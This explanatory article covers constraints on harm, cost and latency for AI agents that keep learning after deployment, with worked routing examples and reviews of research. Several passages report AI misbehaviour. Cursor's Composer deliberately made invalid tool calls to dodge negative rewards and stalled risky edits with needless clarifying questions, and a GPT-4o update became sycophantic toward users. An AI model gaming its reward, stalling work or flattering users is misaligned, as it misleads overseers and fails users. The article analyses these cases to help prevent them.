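# Safety, cost and latency limits as constraints in agents that keep learning after deployment

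## The learning loop of a deployed agent and the kinds of limit it must meet

An AI agent is a program in which a model, now usually a large language model, chooses one action after another until it finishes a task. A customer-support agent, for instance, looks up an order, checks the refund rules, issues the refund and writes the reply. Most agents stop learning when they are released. Developers train and test a version, and it stays the same until they replace it. Some agents keep learning after release because their operators feed the results of live work back into the system. Researchers call this continual learning, which means learning through a stream of changing tasks or conditions.

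The operator of such an agent wants it to succeed at its task while limiting the harm it does, the money it spends and the time it takes. The operator can combine these goals into a scalar reward, a single number per step or episode, by subtracting penalties for harm, cost and delay. Alternatively, the operator can keep each limit as a constraint, which requires a measured quantity to stay at or below a stated level, such as five cents per request. Continual learning makes either option harder to manage, because an update meant to change one quantity tends to change the others, and measurements of last month's version may no longer hold for this month's.

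### One turn of the loop

Each turn of the loop starts with a version of the agent in service. The operator logs its episodes, each of which is one complete piece of work, such as a support request from arrival to final reply. The operator then scores the episodes, uses the scores to make a changed version, tests that version and releases it if it passes. The next turn starts from the traffic that the new version handles.

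Microsoft describes a fairly complete learning loop in a November 2026 guide to its Foundry platform. A schedule or an alert starts the cycle. Software scores live traces (step-by-step records of what the agent did) and tracks quality, tool use, latency and cost. Before changing the agent, engineers rule out other causes of a bad score: a tool outage, a shift in the mix of requests, or a changed grading prompt, which can alter scores even if the agent's behavior stays the same. The platform then samples traces into a dataset, people review the labels, and an optimizer searches over instructions, skills, tool descriptions and models. An engineer reviews the selected candidate, which is deployed only after it passes a regression suite, a held-out set of cases that checks whether what worked before still works.

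*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Airbnb that learns from human support staff. It offers a staff member two draft replies, and the staff member marks the better one, records whether they used it, and flags any knowledge the system lacked. Forty staff annotated more than 5,000 cases this way, and the company retrained its retrieval, ranking and writing models on the results. Updates now take weeks, down from three months under the old offline procedure, and the helpfulness score rose from 0.658 to 0.713. A side experiment shows the risk of judging a model by helpfulness alone. Training on replies that staff had rated clearly better raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766, but citation accuracy fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When the team kept only replies that staff had also adopted, citation accuracy rose to 0.137 and helpfulness fell to 0.718.

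An operator can change an agent by retraining its weights (the model's numerical parameters), rewriting its prompt, adding to a memory it consults, supplying a new tool, or altering the routing, the rule that assigns each request to a model. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) separate acting from training. In their scheme, new observations can change a robot's next action, and memory can retain skills for later, while the weights stay the same; new weights need validation before release. There is a good case for testing the other changes just as strictly. *Beneath the Surface* (Xiaobo Wang, Zimu Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined agents whose harness (the code and instructions around the model) evolves while the weights stay fixed, and found the gains in benchmark scores unreliable and costly. Changes to routing affect cost and latency most directly.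 In *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA replaced the 70-billion-parameter model that routed questions inside a staff assistant with a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, which reached 96% accuracy and improved latency by 70%.

### The case for learning after release

The position paper *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) gives the fullest argument for letting an agent keep learning after release, even though a fixed agent is much easier to test. It concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a numerical reward for what it does, and it calls the usual practice of stopping that learning at release "train-then-fix". The argument has two premises. The first is that the world is more complex than any policy the agent can represent, or can find with the time, data and computing power it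 has. The second is that a reward signal keeps arriving after release, as riders complete trips or programmers accept suggested code. The paper calls a situation where both hold "measurable deployment", and concludes that no policy within the agent's reach stays best there, so the best agent never stops adjusting. Checkers fails the first premise because a program has solved the game, so a fixed policy is enough.

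They trace the need for adjustment to four kinds of change: the agent's own actions alter the situations it faces next; outside conditions drift with seasons, markets and hardware wear; situations arise that training never covered; and goals change, including safety constraints when regulators or managers revise them. Besides Cursor's code-completion system, their main production case is the ride company Lyft, which in 2021 deployed a method of matching drivers to riders that updates itself from live outcomes. Every match relocates a driver and so changes the options for the next match. The system brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue and shortened pickup times. Lyft had first run extensive switchback experiments, which alternate between policies in production to measure the effect of each.

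To the objection that companies already retrain periodically, Behdin and her co-authors concede that this is a form of learning, and complain only that people outside the agent decide when and how it happens. A more serious objection is that engineers can test a fixed policy exhaustively and catalogue its failures before release. Behdin and her co-authors reply that a fixed policy degrades as the world changes, or else needs human intervention, and that both carry risks. This is true, but a policy that improves on completed rides or accepted suggestions may still drift past a limit on harm, because neither signal measures harm. They also advise practitioners to monitor safety constraints online and keep a fallback policy ready. That advice fits the narrower conclusion that learning after release is worth having if something in the loop keeps the other quantities within their limits.

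### Reward, costs and the constrained decision process

Microsoft's guide lists two objectives an operator might choose for an iteration of the loop. One is to raise quality within cost and latency limits, and the other is to lower cost while meeting a minimum quality level and staying within latency limits. In both cases the operator optimizes one quantity and sets limits on the others, which is the structure of the standard mathematical model.

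The model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trace to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. At each step t the agent is in a state sₜ and takes an action aₜ. A policy π is the rule, usually a trained model, by which it chooses the action. The action earns a reward r and also incurs m separate costs c₁ to cₘ. The problem is then to

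maximise E(Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)) over policies π, subject to E(Σₜ γᵗ cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)) ≤ dᵢ for i = 1, …, m.

Here E is the average over the randomness in the policy and the world, and γ is a discount factor that gives later steps less weight (γ = 1 counts all steps equally). Each constraint level dᵢ is in the units of the quantity it limits, so dollars don't need to be converted into seconds. A policy that satisfies every constraint is feasible, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest reward. For a service with no natural end, a long-run average can replace the sum. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) defines continual learning in that form, as maximising average reward under a limit on the agent's computation.

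According to *Web Agent Agentic Reinforcement Learning Decision Model Under Multi-Cost and Failure Risk* (2026), most existing methods handle a single cost over short episodes. The paper combines request budgets, latency and failure risk in one model for agents that browse the web. A support agent also faces several such costs at once. Suppose it can answer each request by a fast path or a slow path. The fast path is one call to a small model. On the slow path, a larger model looks things up and checks its draft. The figures below are invented for illustration.

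| | Success | Cost per request | Latency | Requests with a harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast path | 70% | $0.02 | 3 s | 0.1% |
| Slow path | 90% | $0.10 | 20 s | 0.3% |
| Limit on the average | none | $0.05 | 10 s | 0.2% |
| Mix with 37.5% slow | 77.5% | $0.05 | 9.4 s | 0.175% |

Each request is a one-step episode in which the only action is choosing a path. The policy sends a randomly chosen share x of requests down the slow path. Average cost is 0.02 + 0.08x dollars, which stays within the $0.05 limit as long as x is at most 0.375. Average latency is 3 + 17x seconds, which stays within its limit as long as x is at most 0.412. The harm rate is 0.1 + 0.2x per cent, which stays within its limit as long as x is at most 0.5. Success rises with x, so the best policy within all three limits sets x to 0.375 and resolves 77.5% of requests. Cost is the binding constraint, so relaxing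 the latency or harm limit would not improve the result. Raising the cost limit by one cent per request would let x rise to 0.412, where latency becomes binding.

The random choice is a simplification, since a better router would learn which requests need the slow path.

### Five readings of "latency under 10 seconds"

The mix just computed meets a 10-second limit on average, but 37.5% of customers wait 20 seconds. If the operator had promised that 95% of requests would finish within 10 seconds, the same policy would fail badly, because its 95th percentile is 20 seconds. "Latency under 10 seconds" can mean several constraints, and the best policy depends on which one the operator means.

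| What must stay under 10 seconds | Largest slow share that latency allows | Success, with the cost and harm averages also in force |
|---|---|---|
| The mean over all traffic | 0.412 | 77.5% |
| The 95th percentile | 0.05 | 71.0% |
| The mean of the slowest 5% of requests | 0.021 | 70.4% |
| Every request | 0 | 70.0% |
| Every single action | 1 | 77.5% |

The last row assumes that the slow path consists of four calls of five seconds each, so no single call breaks the limit, but the customer still waits 20 seconds.

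*Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Cho and colleagues, 2022) explains why a limit on the mean is a poor substitute for the other limits. In its example, a car can take two routes to its goal. One has the lower average cost but a long tail of very high-cost trips, so a limit on the average favours the route with the greater chance of disaster. The paper also shows that a percentile limit is equivalent to a limit on the probability of violation. The 95th percentile is at most 10 seconds exactly when at most 5% of requests take longer. A limit on the mean of the worst 5%, known as conditional value at risk, is stricter, as the table shows. For single requests, the percentile limit still fits the CMDP if the operator replaces the cost in seconds with a cost of 1 for any request over 10 seconds and 0 otherwise, and sets the limit at 0.05.

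Engineers who run online services have long distinguished average latency from tail latency, the delay of the slowest requests. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter on running reliable services, describes turning raw latency measurements into a rate, an average or a percentile. For routing language-model requests, *Online Linear Programming for Multi-Objective Routing in LLM Serving* (2026) defines latency as the time from a request's arrival to its final token and gives separate formulas for its average and its tail. Tail latency often limits how much traffic a system can carry, according to *Beyond Prediction* (2026), and scheduling rules that favour short requests can keep the average low while long requests are left waiting. A learning loop that optimises average latency could gradually develop the same problem.

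A real agent's slow path also varies in duration, rather than taking a fixed 20 seconds. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf*, ran a coding agent twice on identical requests with the same random seed. The number of model calls per request differed between the runs by 12.9 on average, or 76% of the mean count. Over a two-hour window, the second run's 95th percentile latency was 30% lower than the first's. A difference that large could put an unchanged agent at 13 seconds in one test and 9 in the next, on opposite sides of the limit. The policy also doesn't control all of the delay. In half of the ten applications that *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) covers, tools, searches and other parts outside the language model dominate the running time, so a slow database can push an agent over its latency limit even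 if the agent hasn't been updated.

### Budgets for a session and the chance of harm

A cost limit can also apply either on average or to every session. If each session has four requests and a budget of $0.20, the same five cents per request as before, the random mix meets the budget on average. But about 48% of sessions would have two or more slow answers and cost at least $0.24. If every session must stay within $0.20, the agent can afford only one slow answer per session, and success falls from 77.5% to 75%.

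A limit on a whole episode can become a limit on each action once the agent tracks its remaining budget. Wachi, Shen and Sui prove that a running total stays within its limit exactly when no step costs more than the budget that remains. After one slow and one fast answer, the support agent has $0.08 left, so it cannot afford the slow path at $0.10. *SeqRoute* (Xu, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses this method to choose between a cheap model and one that costs ten times as much per token. The paper states the limit on expected session cost, but the router is given the remaining budget and the session ends when the money runs out, so the limit works much more like one on every session. The *SeqRoute* router exhausted the budget in under 1% of sessions, compared with more than 31.8% for a router that imitated past choices.

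For harm, the average does bound the probability, because the chance of at least one harmful action in a session can never exceed the expected number of them. At the support agent's rate of 0.175% per request, a four-request session has at most a 0.7% chance of harm. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this to turn a limit on probability into a limit on expected cost, by spreading the permitted chance of violation evenly over the steps of an episode. The two limits are still not equivalent. If one session in 200 contained ten harmful actions and the rest none, the chance of harm would be 0.5% per session, but the expected number would be 5 per 100 sessions. The agent would meet a 1% limit on the probability and break a limit of one expected harmful action per 100 sessions. The chance of harm also grows with the length of the period. At the same rate, the chance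 of at least one harmful action over 1,000 independent requests is about 83%.

### Hard and soft limits, and when they must hold

No single action or episode may break a hard limit. A soft limit has to hold only on average, or the agent may exceed it for a penalty. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) mentions an earlier robotics survey that places probabilistic constraints between the two. Stricter limits usually reduce reward, as Wachi and his co-authors note. In the latency table, success is 7.5 percentage points lower when the 10-second limit applies to every request than when it applies to the average.

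Spending is easy to put under a hard limit because a program can count it. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) gives an agent a fixed allowance of tool calls and output tokens and tracks the remainder at each step, and *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets a hard budget for each task, using a list of tool prices. Harm is harder to limit this way because nobody can look up how much an action will cause before the agent takes it. In the example, both paths sometimes cause harm, so no mix of them satisfies a hard limit of zero harm. The operator would have to change the paths or add a shield, a component outside the policy that blocks or replaces dangerous actions.

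Limits on an agent that keeps learning also differ in when they apply. Wachi, Shen and Sui distinguish algorithms that guarantee safety during training from those that guarantee it only after learning has converged. The weaker guarantee may suffice for a robot that trains in simulation, but it does little for a support agent that learns from interactions with live customers and never converges. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts the stronger requirement that every policy selected to run, including during learning, have an expected cost within the limit, and proves that with high probability all of them do. An individual run may still exceed the limit, and in practice the expected cost has to be estimated by averaging a finite number of runs.

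The feasible mix holds only for the version of the agent on which it was measured. Suppose an update makes the slow path's replies longer and raises its price from $0.10 to $0.12 per request. The old share of 37.5% now costs an average of $0.0575 per request, which is over the limit, and the largest feasible share drops to 30%, even though the routing rule is unchanged.

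## Limits as fixed penalties in the reward

The 37.5% share of slow answers came from stated limits. An operator who uses a scalar reward instead usually sets a weight wᵢ on each cost by hand and trains the agent to maximise

r − w₁c₁ − w₂c₂ − … − wₘcₘ.

Each term is a fixed penalty if the operator chooses its weight before training and doesn't change it afterward. The weight works as an exchange rate. Suppose the support agent earns 1 point for a resolved request and loses 3 points for each dollar it spends. The fast path then scores 0.70 − 3 × 0.02 = 0.64 on average, and the slow path scores 0.90 − 3 × 0.10 = 0.60, so training sends every request down the fast path. The slow path resolves 0.20 more requests for an extra $0.08, so the two paths score equally at 0.20 / 0.08 = 2.5 points per dollar. Below that weight, all traffic goes to the slow path. This calculation doesn't use the $0.05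 limit. At 3 points per dollar the agent spends only $0.02 per request and resolves 70%, although the limit would have allowed 77.5%.

The coding company Cursor trains its agent model, Composer, this way. (SpaceX has since bought the company, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*, and the product is now Grok Build, as Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.) Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a main reward for good code, smaller rewards for style and communication, and penalties for faults such as writing a to-do list and leaving its items unfinished. The team added further terms when new habits appeared in training, such as leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments.

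Time and money enter Composer's reward through a length penalty,

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q)),

where x is a weighted mix of tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q set the curvature. The slope of this curve is (1 + kx)^(−q), so each extra unit of effort costs less than the one before. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for instance, the first unit costs about 1 point and the hundredth about 0.1. Cursor wanted quick answers to easy requests and longer thought on hard ones, and reports that such penalties taught the model efficient habits like making several tool calls in parallel. The curve sets no ceiling, however. On a task that is already long, one more tool call is cheap.

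### Finding the weight

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025, revised 2026), in the position paper *Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, argue that fixed penalties are the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable. They give a mathematical reason, that for some problems no penalty weight leads to the best feasible solution, and a practical one that applies even when a suitable weight exists. The weight sets a trade-off between the objective and the cost, but the resulting cost level is known only after training. An operator who wants a particular level therefore has to train, measure, adjust the weight and train again.

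One example is a small network that classifies handwritten digits and may keep at most 50% of its connections active. The search for a suitable penalty weight began with one value that was too low and one that was too high. Each later attempt used a value between the two that had come closest to the limit.

| Training run | Penalty weight | Connections still active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
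| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

The search stopped at the seventh run because the result was within one percentage point of the target, though still over the limit. Ramirez and colleagues cite earlier work in which a constrained method solved the same problem in one run. They also say that too high a weight reduces performance, but their figures don't show this here, since training accuracy was at least 99.96% in all seven runs. The evidence is therefore about the number of runs, and seven runs matter little for a network that trains in eight minutes but a great deal for a large language model.

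Another of their experiments compares a fixed penalty weight with the setting that replaces it in a constrained method. The task is to sort 400 points into two equal classes while keeping the average predicted probability of one class at 70% or more, which forces some errors. They tried 20 values between 0 and 100 as the fixed weight. The 14 smallest gave averages between 50% and 54%, and the six largest gave 75% or above, so none produced the 70% target. They then used the same 20 values as the step size for a multiplier, a weight that the algorithm raises while the model breaks the limit and lowers when the model meets it with room to spare. Fifteen of the 20 reached 70%, with an accuracy of 84%. The closest fixed weight gave an average of 75%, with an accuracy of 74%.

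The sweep was coarse, which puts fixed weights at a disadvantage. It tested 1 and then 2.15, with nothing in between, and in the successful runs the multiplier settled at about 1.83. Ramirez and colleagues concede in a footnote that a finer sweep may well find a working weight in that gap. The experiment is better evidence that an operator has to choose a fixed weight precisely than that no fixed weight works. Every step size they tried from about 0.002 to 100 worked, whereas a usable weight, if one exists, lies between two neighbouring values on the same grid.

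Both experiments train classifiers on fixed data, whereas an agent's data change with its policy. Evidence for agents is more mixed. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) compared learned multipliers with fixed weights in a controller that had to follow demand while keeping temperatures within limits. The learned multipliers gave the fewest and smallest violations. *OSIL* (2026), which presents a method for learning safe behaviour from recorded examples, tested five settings each of a fixed and an adaptive weight on a simulated navigation task. The adaptive weight consistently produced safer policies but was sensitive to its setting, so the wide tolerance for different settings in the classification experiment may not carry over to agents.

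*Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2024) reports that setting the penalty weight very high often hinders learning and produces policies that still break the constraints. Constrained algorithms can also be too cautious. In the paper's grid world, the agent had to cross five river squares to reach its goal and was allowed exactly five, but two standard constrained algorithms learned to stay at the starting point.

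With several limits, the operator also has to choose the weights together. Suppose the support agent loses 0.005 points for each second of delay, in addition to the penalty on its spending. The slow path's extra 17 seconds then take away 0.085 points, which reduces its advantage from 0.20 to 0.115. The weight on money at which the agent stops preferring the slow path drops from 2.5 to about 1.44 points per dollar. A weight on harm would change it again. Choosing the weights is even harder when the agent learns in service, because the operator must either try each weight on real customers or rely on an offline test that may not match them.

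### Requirements that loosen without a decision

Even a well-chosen weight works only for the reward it was chosen for. Suppose the company decides that resolving a request is worth twice what it had assumed and raises the reward for success to 2 points, but leaves the weight at 3 points per dollar. The fast path now scores 1.40 − 0.06 = 1.34, and the slow path scores 1.80 − 0.30 = 1.50. Training moves all traffic to the slow path, and mean cost rises from $0.02 to $0.10 per request, twice the limit. Mean latency rises to 20 seconds and the harm rate to 0.3%, both also over their limits. The operator could restore the old behaviour by doubling the weight to 6, but only after noticing the problem. If the limits were constraints, the best share of traffic for the slow path would still be 37.5%, because doubling the value of success changes neither which mixes meet the limits nor which of those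 resolves the most requests.

Ordinary learning can cause the same shift without any change to the reward. If success is again worth 1 point and an update raises the share of requests the slow path resolves from 90% to 95%, the slow path scores 0.65 and the fast path 0.64. All the traffic then moves to the slow path, and cost rises fivefold, as before.

A multiplier also has to adjust to a new value after the operator rescales the reward, and the reward's scale can affect how well it adjusts. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) adds a technique that makes its multiplier method independent of the relative scales of reward and cost, so that the method is easier to tune.

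Ramirez and colleagues also see an accountability problem with fixed penalties. To relax a constraint, somebody has to change a stated number, such as $0.05 to $0.06, and coworkers can see the change and object. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning. In one of their examples, a developer requires a language model to give no unsafe responses, but training with a penalty lets through a few in exchange for slightly more helpful answers. The objective doesn't state that trade. The developer can count the unsafe responses afterwards, but the objective contains no limit to compare the count with.

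This argument is strongest when the training objective is the only record of the requirement. An operator could train with penalties and also require every new version to pass a test that its mean cost is at most $0.05. The test would detect the move to the slow path in the example, but it would not provide a better version to release, so the operator would have to go back to searching for a penalty weight.

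At OpenAI, a requirement loosened with no such test in place. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company trains on several reward signals and that their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

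Adding a term to a weighted sum reduces the relative influence of every other term, much as doubling the value of success reduced the influence of cost in the support agent. Flattery could therefore increase without anyone at OpenAI deciding to allow it. Stating a limit on sycophancy would have helped only if OpenAI had also measured it, and the company had no release test for it. Its offline tests generally looked good, and the users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

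### The case for keeping penalties

Ramirez and colleagues set out five counterarguments to their own position. The first, which they accept within its scope, is that a penalty may describe the problem better than a hard limit. Many quantities are things to discourage or trade off rather than requirements, and others are rough proxies with no meaningful threshold. For example, a support team may prefer shorter replies but be unable to say what length is unacceptable.

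Cursor's code-completion system, Tab, is an example of a fixed penalty working well. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain wanted the system to show a suggestion only if the programmer had at least a 25% chance of accepting it. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, which is positive exactly when p is above 25%. This is equivalent to a reward of 1 for each acceptance and a fixed penalty of 0.25 for each suggestion shown. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

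The fixed penalty works because the team wanted a rule for each suggestion and could calculate the penalty from that rule. It would not guarantee an overall acceptance rate of, say, 40%, because that also depends on how predictable the programmers' next edits are. The penalty also has to match the scale of the reward, as in the support example. If the team doubled the value of an acceptance and left the penalty at 0.25, the threshold would fall to 12.5%.

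The next two counterarguments are that fixed penalties are practical and often good enough. A fixed penalty gives the developer one number to optimise with familiar tools, and moderate tuning may produce an acceptable balance. Ramirez and colleagues reply that a multiplier method can keep most of the same training software. In their timings, it lengthened training by 5.2% in one experiment and 1.6% in another. They agree that penalties are often adequate, but argue that an acceptable balance can still violate a non-negotiable requirement.

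The fourth counterargument is that the constrained problem can be hard to solve. Developers have to estimate the constraints from small batches of data, and training may oscillate or even diverge. Methods that stabilise it add more settings to tune. Ramirez and colleagues answer that the penalised problem is just as noisy and moves the difficulty into choosing the weight. That is partly fair, but a fixed weight at least does not change during operation. An adaptive weight that oscillates in a live system could keep an agent over its spending limit for days at a time.

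The last counterargument they address is that a model can satisfy a constraint on its training data and break it on new data. They reply that requirements enforced through penalties need not generalise any better.

Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties whose formula includes the limit from their criticism. Suppose the operator subtracts ρ points from the support agent's reward for each dollar by which its mean cost exceeds $0.05, and nothing below that. Moving all requests from the fast path to the slow one gains 0.20 points and adds $0.08 to the mean cost, so beyond the limit the penalty outweighs the gain whenever ρ is above 2.5. The best policy then sends exactly 37.5% of requests to the slow path. The operator still needs some margin, because doubling the value of success would raise the minimum ρ to 5. Squaring the excess gives a smoother penalty but leaves the mean cost over the limit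 by 1.25/ρ dollars, for values of ρ above 25. Keeping the overspend to a tenth of a cent would take a ρ of 1,250. *CSPO* (2026) notes that smooth penalties typically match the constrained problem only as the coefficient goes to infinity, and that large coefficients can make training noisier and the resulting policies overly cautious.

### Live training at Cursor

Cursor also trains Composer on its users' work, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026) describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Each cycle collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version of the model and turns the users' responses into rewards. The company updates all the model's weights, runs its test suites to look for significant regressions, and releases the new version if the results are good. A cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because the rewards are most useful for correcting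 the version they came from, and training on an older version's behaviour is more likely to reinforce a habit past the point where it helps.

Cursor tested the results on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which serve different versions to different users. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. Fast learning from a combined reward can therefore improve quality without increasing latency. However, these figures are relative changes, and an operator with a 10-second limit would need to know the absolute latency.

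The model also learned two ways to avoid negative rewards without doing better work. One was to make an invalid tool call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so the failure earned no negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls and counting them as negative examples.

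Composer's other habit, which was harder to spot, was putting off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. It learned to do this because part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not be penalised for code it didn't write. These questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward ever made asking less attractive than editing, and the rate of editing would have fallen steeply without intervention. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate.

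Both hacks came from faulty measurement, and a constraint computed from the same data would have the same fault. Suppose an agent fails 20 tasks out of 100 and makes a deliberately broken call on 15 of those 20. If the training process discards the 15, it records 5 failures in 85 tasks, or 5.9%. A constraint of at most 10% failures would appear to hold while the true rate was 20%, and a multiplier would fall, reducing the pressure to avoid failure. An agent could also satisfy a limit on the share of bad edits by making no edits at all. Adding a minimum rate of editing might have stopped the decline sooner, but only if someone had thought to count edits before the model stopped making them.

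Jackson and colleagues argue that such hacks are more likely to be caught in live use than in simulation, because real users want their work done and complain when it isn't, so each hack serves as a bug report. This is plausible for broken tool calls, which leave the user with nothing. It is less reassuring for behaviour that users enjoy, as OpenAI's trial with the sycophantic model showed, or for harm to people who don't use the product.

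A penalty can have little effect on training even when the fault is measured correctly. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of a run with hundreds of tool calls in which the model once calls a tool that doesn't exist, receives an error message and carries on. This single mistake barely changes the final reward. For Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and recorded how the hint changed the model's probabilities for its next action. It then trained the model, without the hint, towards those probabilities for that turn only. A larger penalty would have made the error count for more, but the reward for the whole run would still not have shown which call was wrong. A multiplier has the same weakness because it changes only the size of the penalty.

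## Whether any scalar reward can express a limit

Even an operator who could try every penalty weight would fail if no weight led to the right policy. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single number the agent receives over time. Resolving as many requests as possible at an average of at most $0.05 each seems to be a goal in this sense, so if the hypothesis is right, some reward should express it.

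### The conditions on a goal

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) work out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. Because chance affects which history occurs, the ranking also covers lotteries over histories. One policy is better than another if it produces a better lottery. They prove that a reward can reproduce the ranking if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms.

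The first four come from the economic theory of expected utility. Completeness means that the ranking compares any two lotteries, and transitivity rules out cycles. Independence means that if A ranks above B, then a 30% chance of A with C otherwise ranks above a 30% chance of B with C otherwise, and likewise for any other percentage. Continuity means that if A ranks above B and B above C, some blend of A and C is exactly as good as B. These four already guarantee a reward of a kind, but the reward for a step may depend on everything that came before it. The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, removes that dependence. It requires that putting the same step t in front of two histories always multiplies the difference in their value by the same factor γ(t), between 0 and 1. The value u of a history h with t in front is then

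u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h),

which is a discounted sum of rewards that each depend on a single step.

A limit on an average violates independence. Suppose the operator of the support agent ranks every mix within the $0.05 limit above every mix outside it, and ranks the mixes within the limit by success. Sending all requests down the fast path then ranks above sending them all down the slow path, which costs $0.10 per request. Now suppose 70% of requests must take the fast path, and the operator chooses only for the other 30%. Sending those down the slow path brings the average cost across all requests to $0.044, which is within the limit, and resolves 76% of all requests, compared with 70% if they all take the fast path. The slow path now ranks higher, but independence requires the ranking to stay the same when the same 70% is added to both options.

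The limit also violates continuity. The mix with 37.5% slow answers ranks above all-fast, which ranks above all-slow. Adding even a little more slow traffic to that mix breaks the limit and drops it below all-fast, so no blend of the mix and all-slow is exactly as good as all-fast. Bowling and colleagues use a four-history example to show both violations. Their independence case is sound, but their continuity case treats one history as infeasible even though it is feasible by their own table.

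*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) restates a related result that no reward depending only on the most recent state can express some sets of acceptable policies. Suppose the support agent handles two kinds of request, and the budget covers the slow path for either kind but not for both. The operator would accept either policy that uses the slow path for one kind and the fast path for the other. A reward that makes both of these policies best has to make the two paths equally good for each kind of request, so it also makes it best to use the slow path for both kinds, which exceeds the budget.

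### The price at which every mix ties

With a weight of w points per dollar, a support agent that sends a share x of requests down the slow path scores

0.70 + 0.20x − w(0.02 + 0.08x).

This is a straight line in x. It slopes up when w is below the break-even weight of 2.5 points per dollar and down when w is above it, so the best policy is either all-slow or all-fast. At exactly 2.5, every mix scores 0.65, so the 37.5% mix ties with the all-slow policy, which spends twice the limit.

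In one sense 2.5 is the correct weight on cost, because relaxing the limit by a tenth of a cent would raise the success rate by 0.25 percentage points, or 2.5 successes per dollar. The operator could therefore know exactly how much the limit reduces success and still not know what share x of requests to send down the slow path. Adding penalties for latency and harm would still leave the score linear in x.

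The reinforcement learning researcher Csaba Szepesvári explains the general pattern in a 2020 blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state. For any fixed reward, the total is a weighted sum of these frequencies, and the frequencies that policies can produce form a shape with flat faces. The weighted sum always has a maximum at a corner, and each corner is a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state. A limit on average cost cuts through the shape and creates new corners partway along its edges. The 37.5% mix is one of these new corners, on the edge between all-fast and all-slow, so under a fixed reward it can at most tie for best.

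### A best policy that depends on where the agent starts

Szepesvári's example has two states, left and right. In the left state, the agent can stay and earn nothing, or move right and earn +1 on the main reward and −1 on a second. In the right state, it stays there and earns +1 on both. Only the first step counts, and the expected second reward must be at least zero.

Suppose the agent starts on the left with probability β, and stays there with probability p. The second reward then averages β(p − 1) + 1 − β. When β is above one half, the constraint requires p to be at least (2β − 1)/β. The main reward falls as p rises, so the best choice is this minimum. If 80% of starts are on the left, p is 0.75. The 20% of starts on the right each add 1 to the second reward, which offsets the loss of 1 from moving right in a quarter of the starts on the left.

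If 60% of starts are on the left, p falls to one third. The best behaviour on the left changes even though the actions and rewards there stay the same. This never happens without constraints, because an ordinary decision process has a policy that is best for every starting distribution. It matters for an agent that keeps learning, because a policy that meets the limit can break it when the mix of incoming work changes. For example, if the share of starts on the left rises from 60% to 80% and the agent keeps p at one third, the second reward drops from zero to −0.33.

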